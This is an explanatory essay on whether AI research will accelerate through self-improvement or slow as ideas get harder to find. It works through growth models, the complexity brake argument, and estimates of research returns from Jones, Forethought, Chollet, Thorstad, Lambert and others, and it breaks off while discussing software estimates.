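# The argument that growing research complexity will slow AI progress

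## The two hypotheses and the model that separates them

AI companies now use AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, summarise research papers and produce training data, and some researchers expect later systems to run whole research projects by themselves. If that happens, better AI should speed up AI research, which should in turn produce better AI. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each advance may make the next one harder, and a laboratory that keeps adding capable workers could need all of them just to maintain its pace. Forecasters disagree about which effect is stronger.

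The best-known argument for the first force comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is one of those activities. Its successors could design better machines still, so he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a singularity to this paper.

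A machine that designs better machines will set off an intelligence explosion, as Good concluded, only if the difficulty of each new design does not grow faster than the machines' ability to design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that even fully automated research may not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input holds back self-improvement.

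An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at research to far beyond it, and a take-off forecast is an estimate of how long that period will last. The acceleration hypothesis is that AI's help to AI research will outweigh the rising difficulty of that research, so progress will speed up. The slowdown hypothesis is that the rising difficulty will outweigh the help, so progress will slow. Someone can accept the slowdown hypothesis and still have a short timeline, since AI might reach human level at research soon and then improve only slowly.

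### A model of research that gets harder

Economists had already met this pair of forces in the study of long-run growth. Many models of the early 1990s implied that an economy doing more research would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified model that fitted the record. Its core is one equation for research, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

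rate of improvement of A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A stands for the stock of ideas in economics and for algorithmic efficiency in the study of AI. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the training compute (computing power spent on training) needed to reach a fixed level of capability halves. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of A, or one every nine months.

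R is research effort, the combined input of people, AI systems doing research, and compute for experiments.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort at a given time increases progress. Doubling the effort doubles progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, for instance because many researchers duplicate one another's work.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder. Its role is clearest after dividing both sides by A, which is the form that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses:

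growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

With β = 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage growth. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth from a given effort, and with β = 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter.

"Harder" here refers to proportional gains. When β is between 0 and 1, the exponent 1−β in the first equation is positive, so earlier discoveries make researchers more productive in absolute terms, but not by enough to keep percentage growth constant. The fact that today's researchers have far better tools and methods than their predecessors therefore does not refute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. When β is above 1, absolute gains also become harder.

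Returns to research, r, is λ divided by β. It is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. These two descriptions agree exactly if λ = 1, and they also agree for other values of λ if effort grows at a steady rate. Suppose a field has used a thousand researcher-years so far. The next thousand will multiply A by about 1.6 if r = 0.7, and by about 2.6 if r = 1.4.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons to expect research to follow this equation. First, if a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort should bring a roughly constant number of further advances. If each advance improves the software by some percentage, the software then doubles a fixed number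 of times per doubling of effort. Second, the costs of many technologies follow a similar pattern, falling by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. But Forethought concedes that most of this support is speculative or indirect, and that a mistake in the equation's form could overturn its analysis. The same caution applies to slowdown arguments that use the equation.

### When people supply the effort

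Suppose that people do the research and that effort grows at a steady percentage rate. A then settles into steady growth too, at r times the growth rate of effort. This is because, in the second equation, the growth rate of A stays constant only when R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of A. If A grows faster than this, A^β grows faster than R^λ, and the growth of A slows towards the steady rate. The reverse happens if A grows more slowly.

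If effort doubles every 24 months, A doubles about every 34 months when r = 0.7 and about every 17 months when r = 1.4. Progress doesn't slow in either case as long as effort keeps doubling, even though research productivity, meaning proportional progress per unit of effort, halves every 24 months.

Research productivity falls equally fast in the two cases because, along a steady path, it falls at the same rate that effort grows, regardless of r. A chart of declining research productivity therefore cannot by itself show whether r is high or low. Estimating r requires comparing the growth of A with the growth of effort.

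Computer chips show that ideas can get harder to find without growth slowing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010. Jones reports that chip density grew at a stable rate of about 35% a year, but that by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. If β had been 0, that effort would have raised the growth rate 18-fold. Jones estimates that β for chips is only about 0.2, because density grew much faster than research effort. For the US economy as a whole, he estimates that it is about 3, taking λ as 1. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the effect on growth was very different.

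Steady progress of this kind depends on effort that keeps growing. US research employment grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 and by 2.1% a year afterwards. In Jones's model, a permanent slowdown like this eventually reduces growth by the same proportion. If effort levels off, A continues to rise but its growth rate falls towards zero. If effort shrinks at a steady rate, A approaches a ceiling. The slowdown hypothesis could therefore hold largely regardless of how good AI becomes at research, if the supply of money, chips and people stopped growing as fast. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints on compute.

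### When AI supplies the effort

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run two, so research effort doubles whenever A doubles. This assumes that the compute needed to train a system and the compute needed to run it fall together. Algorithmic efficiency as defined above concerns training, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run them, and Forethought warns that evidence about training efficiency does not translate directly into evidence about running efficiency.

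Forethought illustrates the loop with a toy model in which AI systems write papers. At first the chips can run one system, which writes one paper a month. Doubling efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two systems take three months, and if the one after that needs eighteen, four systems take four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling comes faster. The number of papers per doubling rises in both versions, but progress slows only if that number more than doubles each time, because the workforce exactly doubles.

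In the general model, replacing R with A gives a growth rate of A^(λ−β). As A rises, growth slows if β is larger than λ (r below 1) and speeds up if r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows this for λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1.43 | 1 | 0.71 |
| First four doublings, in months | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 9.8, 8.1, 6.6 |
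| Research effort per doubling, relative to the one before | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 53 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |

The time needed for the first few doublings differs by only months across the three columns, but the time needed for the first ten differs by decades. Forethought's best guess for AI software on fixed hardware is a range of about 0.5 to 2, which covers all three columns.

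With r = 1.4, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 67 months. This can't happen in reality, and limits will intervene well before then. A fixed stock of chips can only support so much capability, however good the software, and r must fall towards zero as AI nears that limit. Jones makes a similar point about whole economies: if there is a best possible idea, the stock of knowledge has a maximum, which stops growth from becoming infinite. The dispute is over how far away the limits are. Forethought sees no good reason to think they lie only slightly above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research. If that is right, r could stay above 1 through a very large improvement before it drops.

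A value of r below 1 does not guarantee a gentle take-off, either. The arrival of fully automated research might bring a sudden jump in effort, because the chips used to train a system can then run a huge number of copies of it. Forethought works through a case where software is already doubling in a month when this happens, with r = 0.7. The following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each takes about 35% longer than the last, but AI software still improves roughly thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Progress would be slowing throughout that year, so the slowdown hypothesis would be true in that sense, but the year might still be alarming.

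Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that keeps speeding up while human labour and compute stay fixed. Forethought uses "software intelligence explosion" for very fast progress of this sort driven by better software alone. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that a 1% rise in A must raise the rate of improvement of A by more than 1%. A rise in A can affect that rate in two ways. Existing ideas directly affect the discovery of new ones, which contributes 1−β. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more algorithms, which contributes λ in the simple case above. The total, 1−β+λ, exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is again the condition that r is above 1.

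Their version usefully splits the loop into its links. The strength of the route through capability is the product of how strongly capability responds to better algorithms and how strongly research responds to greater capability, so a weak link weakens the whole loop. Either response can change over time, so acceleration at one moment may not last. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged, from what they call a rough calculation, that the loop was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though apparently strengthening.

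### People and AI together

In 2026, people and AI systems share the work of AI research and companies keep adding chips, so the research fits neither case. The equation also covers this mixture. Progress holds steady when effort doubles 1/r times for every doubling of A, speeds up when effort grows faster than that, and slows when it grows more slowly.

With r = 0.7, steady progress needs about 1.43 doublings of effort per doubling of A. Fully automated research on fixed chips supplies one of these, so new chips would have to supply the remaining 0.43. The threshold at r = 1 therefore applies to fully automated research on fixed compute. If research is fully automated but companies keep adding chips, progress slows only if r is below 1 and the stock of chips grows too slowly to make up the difference. With r = 1.4, steady progress needs only about 0.71 doublings, which the AI systems more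 than supply once they do all the research. While they do only part of it, their contribution may fall short, and people and chips still have to fill the gap.

Jones gives a formula for the intermediate stage in a whole economy, where machines do a share α (alpha) of research tasks and a growing economy pays for more machines. Long-run growth of A is then n ÷ (β−α), where n is the growth rate of the population. If β = 2/3 and the population grows by 1% a year, A grows by 1.5% a year with no automation, 3% with a third of the tasks automated, and 6% with half of them automated. When the automated share reaches two-thirds, there is no steady rate and growth explodes. Growth can therefore explode before automation is complete, which is a point in favour of the acceleration hypothesis.

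Jones then objects to his own formula. Computers, lasers, laboratory instruments and the internet have automated parts of research for a century, yet US growth has not risen. Growth might have fallen without them, and nobody can check, but he takes the record as a sign that the formula is incomplete. One fix he mentions is to treat research tasks as poor substitutes for one another, so that the tasks machines cannot yet do limit overall progress. The explosion may then wait until automation is nearly complete, even where the simple formula puts the threshold at two-thirds.

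### What "getting harder" can mean

People who say that AI research is getting harder may mean that research productivity is falling, that progress is slowing in calendar time, or that progress is failing to accelerate. These are separate claims, but people often use evidence for one to support another.

Research productivity falls under both hypotheses. It falls in every column of the table, including the one that ends in runaway growth. With r = 1.4, each doubling requires 64% more research effort than the one before but takes 18% less time. A defender of the acceleration hypothesis can therefore accept all the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find and still argue that the workforce is growing faster than the difficulty.

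Under the slowdown hypothesis, progress slows in calendar time. For that to happen, A must take longer and longer to double, which means that research effort must fail to keep up with growing difficulty.

Failure to accelerate is the weaker hypothesis, because it holds under steady exponential growth (the middle column) as well as under every kind of slowdown. It is enough to refute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But it gives little support to the expectation that AI will stay near its present level, since doubling every 12 months is still a thousandfold gain in ten years.

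*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, addresses the gap between the first two claims by counting the work an achievement takes. It argues that progress can speed up in calendar time even while comparable advances take more and more work, as long as resources grow faster than the work required. Writing, printing and digital networks had this effect on earlier research because they let more people work in parallel and spared them from repeating what others had done. The research model can reproduce the pattern with r as low as 0.7. If the stock of chips doubles each time A doubles, each doubling of A takes about 35% more computation than the last, but the doubling times still fall from 12 months to 8.1 and then 5.4.

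Sunehag cites GitHub activity as a sign that resources for AI development are expanding in this way. The code-hosting site reported 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of this activity ends up as training data, but the increase does not show that AI research became faster, because most of the code may have nothing to do with AI and a commit can be trivial.

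The unit of work matters here too. In the r = 1.4 column, the effort per doubling rises by 64% when measured in AI researcher-months. But the chips are fixed and each doubling finishes 18% sooner than the last, so the computation per doubling falls by 18%. Sunehag counts self-improvement as recursive only if each new system, built with its predecessor's help, needs less work than its predecessor did for a similar advance, or gets a bigger advance from the same resources. The r = 1.4 case passes this test and the r = 0.7 case fails it if work is measured in computation, but both appear to be getting harder if it is measured in researcher-months.

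Sunehag also counts human effort separately from machine computation, because AI can reduce one while increasing the other. If people and machines can work fully in parallel, an improvement takes as long as the slower of them needs. Suppose a new training method requires six months of a research team's time and two months on the company's chips, so it takes at least six months. If coding agents cut the team's share to three months but double the computation, the minimum drops to four months. After that, saving more of the team's time would not speed up the improvement, because the computation would still take four months.

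## The complexity brake argument and its premises

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" that slows a science as the things scientists must understand grow more intricate. Many defenders of the slowdown hypothesis still use their term.

The complexity brake argument was a response to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expected the singularity by 2045. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that technologies, like other evolving systems, tend to change at an exponentially increasing rate, and that people invent a new technology whenever an old one nears its limits. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his estimate that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate, rather than 100.

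Allen and Greaves's case against him has four steps:

1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware.
2. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.
3. Understanding of cognition gets harder to extend the deeper it goes.
4. Progress towards the software will therefore be too slow for a singularity by 2045.

The complexity brake is Allen and Greaves's claim that a natural system gets harder to understand as scientists study it more closely, because they need more and more specialised knowledge and have to keep expanding their theories. Their main example is the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. They also argue that breakthroughs come irregularly, which is a separate point because a field with irregular breakthroughs can still speed up on average.

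Paul Allen and Mark Greaves were less absolute than some people who quote them. They supposed that a singularity might happen one day, and The Dish includes their concession that the rise in complexity must eventually end because the brain is finite.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out the argument premise by premise. It identifies three routes to the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought each was unlikely to work by 2045. Duplicating a brain from scans would still require knowing how its parts behave, and the complexity brake would also slow AI research from scratch. AI Impacts judges that there is too little support to evaluate the argument. Allen says that progress is slow and that there is far to go, but without a measure of either, nobody can tell whether AI will arrive before a particular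 date.

The argument also addresses a different question from the slowdown hypothesis. It is about when human-level AI will arrive, and in it human scientists do all the research. Someone could accept all four steps, expect human-level AI in 2100, and still expect an intelligence explosion in 2101. To use the argument against a fast take-off, later writers had to show that the complexity brake also holds when AI systems do the research.

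### Whether understanding has to come first

Hardly anyone disputes that AI needs software as well as hardware, but the claim that the software requires a deep understanding of cognition drew objections within days. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* (2011), thought Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence as a precondition.

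The economist Robin Hanson also criticized Allen's reasoning, according to the same thread. Hanson has long argued that people with good scans and good models of a brain's cells could emulate the brain, or run a working copy of it on a computer, without a theory of how the cells together produce thought. One commenter wondered whether Hanson had underestimated the requirements, since an emulation might also need the strength of every connection between neurons. Another agreed that connection strengths matter, as does the way they change, but expected engineers to manage both within about 25 years. Hanson's approach avoids the need for a theory of the whole brain, but much of Allen's concern about the brain's parts still applies.

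The AI systems of the 2020s came from deep learning, not from scanning or emulating the brain. In 2012 a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies later trained far larger networks to predict text. Engineers choose a network's structure and a training objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers until it performs well. Nobody writes the rules the finished network follows, and the engineers do not need a theory of how people see or speak.

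Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, that language models have exceeded human performance on advanced mathematics problems, yet sometimes fail at elementary-school ones, or answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. The people who built these models could not have designed this pattern, and they find it puzzling. The premise that understanding must come first is therefore wrong as a general claim. A narrower version might still be true, that only a theory of cognition can fix the remaining failures. Mitchell's observation that these failures have persisted as the systems progressed gives it some support, but it's a much smaller claim than the one Allen and Greaves made.

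AI researchers still need to understand their own training methods and data. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes the work in *State of play of AI progress* (2025) as poking around in data, building intuitions and launching speculative training runs. When his team built the model Tülu 3, a small dataset meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning, which he calls a lucky find. This discovery did not require a theory of the mind, but others like it could well become rarer as training grows more complex. The complexity brake can therefore apply to AI research even though Allen and Greaves were wrong about the reason.

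### What Kurzweil's reply answers

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he was paraphrasing. He had a better answer to Allen's remark that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. In a passage that the blogger Al Fin (2011) reprinted, Kurzweil pointed out that most scientific laws, like those of thermodynamics, emerge from many events at a finer level. The pressure of a gas is predictable even though the path of each molecule is not.

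Kurzweil's comparison of breakthroughs to molecules in a gas is a fair reply to the point about irregular breakthroughs, because unpredictable discoveries could add up to a smooth trend. It does not rebut the complexity brake argument, because a smooth trend can also slope downwards. The comparison also makes Kurzweil's case look stronger than it is. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, and physicists can explain why their behaviour averages out. Major breakthroughs are few, and the main reason to expect their trend to continue is that it has continued so far.

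Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design can't be as intricate as Allen and Greaves feared, because the genome holds far too little information to specify every circuit separately. But a short set of instructions can produce something that is very hard to understand. Deep learning later provided an example that supports both sides, since a fairly short training program can produce a network that its makers struggle to explain but can still use and improve.

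### Tainter's law and the patent counts

Later writers combined the complexity brake with an older theory about societies. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as more officials, specialists and infrastructure. Each addition brings less benefit than the one before, and all of them need upkeep, so the society eventually becomes vulnerable to shocks it could once have absorbed.

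Maintaining old systems reduces R, the effort available for new work in the research model. Allen and Greaves's argument does not include this upkeep. If upkeep takes a constant share of effort, progress is slower throughout, but the condition for acceleration does not change. Upkeep causes a continuing slowdown only if its share keeps rising.

A widely repeated paragraph, which Lambert quotes, joins the brake to Tainter's law and offers patents as evidence. It states that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has declined since. The claim goes back to Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, whose study contains no such series. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, made two separate counts:

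- **Events.** He took 7,198 important events in science and technology since the Dark Ages from a published list and divided the number per year by the world's population. His fitted curve peaks in 1873.
- **Patents.** He divided the patents issued to US residents each year by the US population. This series peaks in 1916 and turns upwards in the 1990s.

The paragraph seems to have used the date of the first peak for the patents. The later upswing was not small, either. Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting* that the patent rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999.

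Huebner concluded that technology had reached about 85% of an economic limit and would reach 90% in 2018. His data are too weak to support this conclusion. He divides the number of innovations by the whole population, most of whom are not researchers. He acknowledges that the 20th century produced more innovations than the 19th, so the rate per person fell only because population grew faster. At best he measured a rough form of research productivity, which would decline under both the slowdown and the acceleration hypotheses.

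The list of events also depends on what its compilers thought important. For example, it has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. Huebner argues that minor entries like these hide an even steeper decline, but compilers may also miss recent work whose importance is not yet clear. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) found a strong correlation (0.865) between Huebner's index and figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. This makes it less likely that one compiler's taste explains the decline, though different historians may share a bias towards older achievements.

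The patent series is weaker still. The Adam Smith Institute notes that patent laws changed a great deal over the period. The AI researcher François Chollet raises a more basic objection in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), arguing that the number of patents filed per year measures how many people work in a field, not how fast the field advances. He was criticising people who cite rising patent totals as proof of exponential progress, but his objection also weakens Huebner's falling series. If he is right, patents per head mostly track the share of the population that works on inventions.

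In *Productivity of Invention*, Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky later used patent records to test whether innovation in the US would remain as productive as it had been. They concluded that the optimistic view "may be unwarranted".

Huebner suggests that the decline in innovation might reflect the limits of the human brain rather than of technology, and he lists AI among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again. So even someone who trusts his numbers need not expect AI progress to slow down.

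### Linear progress from exponential effort

Chollet also made his own argument for a slowdown, claiming that science advances roughly linearly even though its resources grow exponentially. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the 20th century, yet in his judgement physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He thinks this happens because the first people in a field make the discoveries that offer the most impact for the least work.

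He supports this with a small simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and each picks the set of remaining discoveries with the highest total impact within that limit. Over 100 trials, the first researcher averaged 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

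Chollet then imagines an AI that researches AI. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next, but is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Their total value therefore approaches a ceiling, and so does the speed-up. Because the discoveries keep getting smaller while the speed-up levels off, the AI's rate of progress falls towards zero unless someone gives it exponentially growing computing power.

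The conclusion depends on discoveries shrinking by a fixed fraction, but the three results he reports don't follow that pattern. Impact falls by 61% from the first researcher to the second and by 21% from the second to the third. The totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are close to the 801, 1,133 and 1,387 they would be if they grew with the square root of total effort.

If impact stands for A, square-root growth means that r is 0.5. Exponentially growing human effort would then produce exponential progress, at half the rate at which effort grows, rather than linear progress. Progress would be linear if AI did all the research on fixed chips, because with r = 0.5 (and λ = 1) each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last. Chollet's simulation therefore supports his view that a self-improving AI would not improve explosively, but not his view that it would soon stagnate, at least until it had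 used up most of the discoveries. He has a reason to expect eventual stagnation, since he assumes that both the discoveries and the new fields that breakthroughs open up are finite. But he says he has no data for the distributions he chose.

Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose A doubles every year and each doubling adds ten points to a test score. The score then rises in a straight line while A grows about a thousandfold in a decade. Someone who judges progress by how much better people understand physics may be using a scale like the test score. In that case, linear progress from exponential resources could describe the same world as the steady exponential growth in Jones's model.

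### The burden of proof

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, which Allen and Greaves doubted. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he questions the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving systems will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, is a thousand times higher just before 18 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

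Thorstad argues that claims like this start with a low probability and need correspondingly strong evidence. Past acceleration is not enough evidence, because fast growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued on its existing pattern. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a projection of around 11 billion people by 2100.

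Thorstad then gives evidence that ideas get harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He also cites Moore's law, using figures from Bloom and colleagues, because chipmakers needed ever more research to sustain it. Kurzweil's supporters cite the same law for the opposite conclusion because they focus on how much chips improved rather than on how much research that took.

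Thorstad adds that bottlenecks and physical limits could hold back self-improvement. He also asks what quantity is supposed to be growing. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and he doubts that anyone has a notion of intelligence that both supports singularity arguments and implies that machines have become 33 million times more intelligent.

The burden of proof is a good reason not to be confident in Bostrom's model, but it does little to support expecting a slowdown, since many outcomes lie between the two. Intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years without counting as an explosion on Thorstad's account. Forethought's example with r = 0.7, where software improves thirtyfold in under a year even as progress slows, also falls outside the claim he disputes. The starting probability also depends on how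 the claim is described. Growth towards infinity sounds extraordinary, but r = 1.1 is not obviously a more extraordinary value for AI research than r = 0.9, and that difference determines whether fully automated research on fixed chips speeds up or slows down.

### Self-improvement with losses

Lambert first applied the brake to modern AI in April 2025, in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI agents eventually make AI research a hundred times faster. Lambert argued that AI products were becoming layered systems. GPT-4 answered every query from a single set of learned weights, whereas ChatGPT had come to also use search, code execution and memory. He expected each change to matter less as layers were added. He does not measure this effect, and a new layer can also make the others more valuable, for instance when search gives a better model more information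 to use.

He proposed watching how companies divide their computing power between research and serving customers. If research strongly accelerated further research, companies would give research priority. He expected its share to fall.

In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert concedes that AI models are becoming central to AI development. He also expects a year or more of rapid progress and thinks AI could soon pass as a replacement for most remote workers, but he still expects the trend to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. His position retains the complexity brake without Allen and Greaves's long timeline.

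Lambert argues that recursive self-improvement has to meet three conditions, and he thinks friction will keep it from meeting any of them. The loop must be closed, so that models keep producing further models. It must amplify itself, so that each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last. And it must keep running without losing efficiency.

These conditions are stricter than the acceleration hypothesis needs. In Jones's simple formula, growth can explode while people still do part of the research, so the loop need not be fully closed. If friction lowered r from 1.8 to 1.4, self-improvement would also be lossy but still accelerate on fixed chips. Lambert's case therefore depends on how large the losses are, and he does not estimate them.

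The first of Lambert's three sources of friction is that AI can so far automate only narrow research. The researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a tool that lets agents run experiments to reduce a model's prediction error, and Lambert agrees that this works for a single measure. But a lower error does not guarantee a more useful model, and a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's skills and behaviour, lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a set of methods for automating model design, which never changed his job. That precedent is fairly weak, because AutoML searched for new designs and settings, while coding agents can rewrite the whole experiment. Lambert expects agents to go further than AutoML did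 and to take over basic model research.

The second friction is that each extra agent working in parallel adds less than the one before, partly because similar models propose similar ideas and partly because people have to supervise the agents.

The third is that people decide who gets money and computing power. Lambert doubts that companies will let AI systems decide how to use billions of dollars' worth of computing. He calls this friction minor but permanent. It may be less permanent than he thinks, since it depends on what companies choose. In 2025 he called competition the most proven driver of AI performance, and it could also push a company to give its agents more control if a rival gained by doing so.

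### The separate mechanisms

Allen and Greaves used the term "complexity brake" to mean that advances in understanding take more and more work. In later versions of the argument, the term also covers several other mechanisms, each of which could operate without the others.

| Mechanism | Effect in the research model |
|---|---|
| People make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work | Raises β |
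| A more intricate system needs more upkeep, and its parts depend on one another | Leaves less of R for new work, or shrinks the gain from each change |
| Extra researchers or agents repeat one another's work | Lowers λ |
| One necessary input, such as experiments or human judgement, grows slowly | Holds R back even when other inputs grow fast |
| AI can do only narrow research tasks | Limits how much AI adds to R |
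| A line of improvement runs out or meets a physical limit | Pushes r towards zero |
| Companies stop adding money and chips | Slows the growth of R, however good AI is at research |

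## Whether ideas in AI are getting harder to find

Much of the evidence that discoveries take more and more work comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results across various industries, products and firms, and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere they looked. Using this finding against the acceleration hypothesis requires showing that it also holds for AI research, and that the difficulty there rises fast enough to put r below 1.

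### Chips, firms and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues calculate research productivity by dividing growth by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing total research spending by the average wage of a skilled worker. If that wage is $100,000, an industry that spends $10 billion on research has 100,000 effective researchers, even if much of the money goes to equipment.

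Jones reports an 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law, a figure that comes from this method. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that chip researchers' productivity has declined by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every decade.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, so one would expect it to take more people than the first. The objection to the wording is reasonable, but percentage growth is the right standard for AI because each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

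The chip result, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, also gives limited support to the slowdown hypothesis, because each doubling of cumulative research still produced several doublings of performance per dollar. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Tom Davidson that r, the number of such doublings, was historically about 7 for computing hardware, and about 5 between 2006 and 2022 for the graphics chips used in AI. It warns that these figures may be somewhat too high.

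The US economy as a whole looks very different. Economists often use total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain, as a stand-in for A. Total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, so r is about 0.27. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted a fuller model to the same yearly figures and estimated r at about 0.25.

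But these data give only weak evidence that research effort affected productivity at all. Both series rose so steadily together that 67 years of data are only about as useful as 3 for separating λ from β. A statistical test could not rule out that λ was zero (p = 0.13), in which case the number of researchers would have made no difference. Someone who already believes that research drives productivity can accept the low value of r, but the data give little independent support for that belief.

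Teresa Fort and four co-authors dispute the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. According to Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, they used more than four decades of data on US firms to study separately how research spending produces ideas and how ideas contribute to firm growth. They found that firms got, if anything, more ideas per research dollar over time, and that ideas continued to raise firms' growth about as much as before. Trends that affected all firms, regardless of their ideas, held growth down.

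The two sets of results can differ because Bloom and colleagues divide growth by research effort, so anything that lowers growth looks like a fall in research productivity. The Economic Innovation Group suggests several possible causes outside research, including slower spread of ideas from leading firms to other firms and slower growth of the workforce. Either could lower the ratio for the whole economy even if researchers worked as well as ever.

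Fort's approach also has a weakness because it relies on patents, which do not all represent the same amount of progress. The stable link between ideas and firm growth partly addresses this problem, but a firm can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, which does not advance technology overall.

A drag on the growth of firms cannot explain the chip result, though, because growth in chip density did not slow. Critics have to question the count of researchers instead, as Guzey and colleagues did in 2021. Erdil and colleagues describe them as arguing that other reasonable measures of effort change the conclusion, especially for Moore's law. Algorithmic efficiency is also a technical measure, so AI research faces the same difficulty in measuring effort, even where its results are clear.

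### Estimates of r for software

If efficiency and effort in a field each grow at a steady rate, dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's gives an estimate of r. If efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, the estimate is 1.5.

Erdil and colleagues made such estimates for four kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of different authors who published papers on each subject. They had only one average rate of improvement for each field, too little to fit the model in the ordinary way, so they started from a wide range of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the single rate to narrow it. The doubling times for authors in the table follow from the simple ratios they report alongside the fuller estimates.

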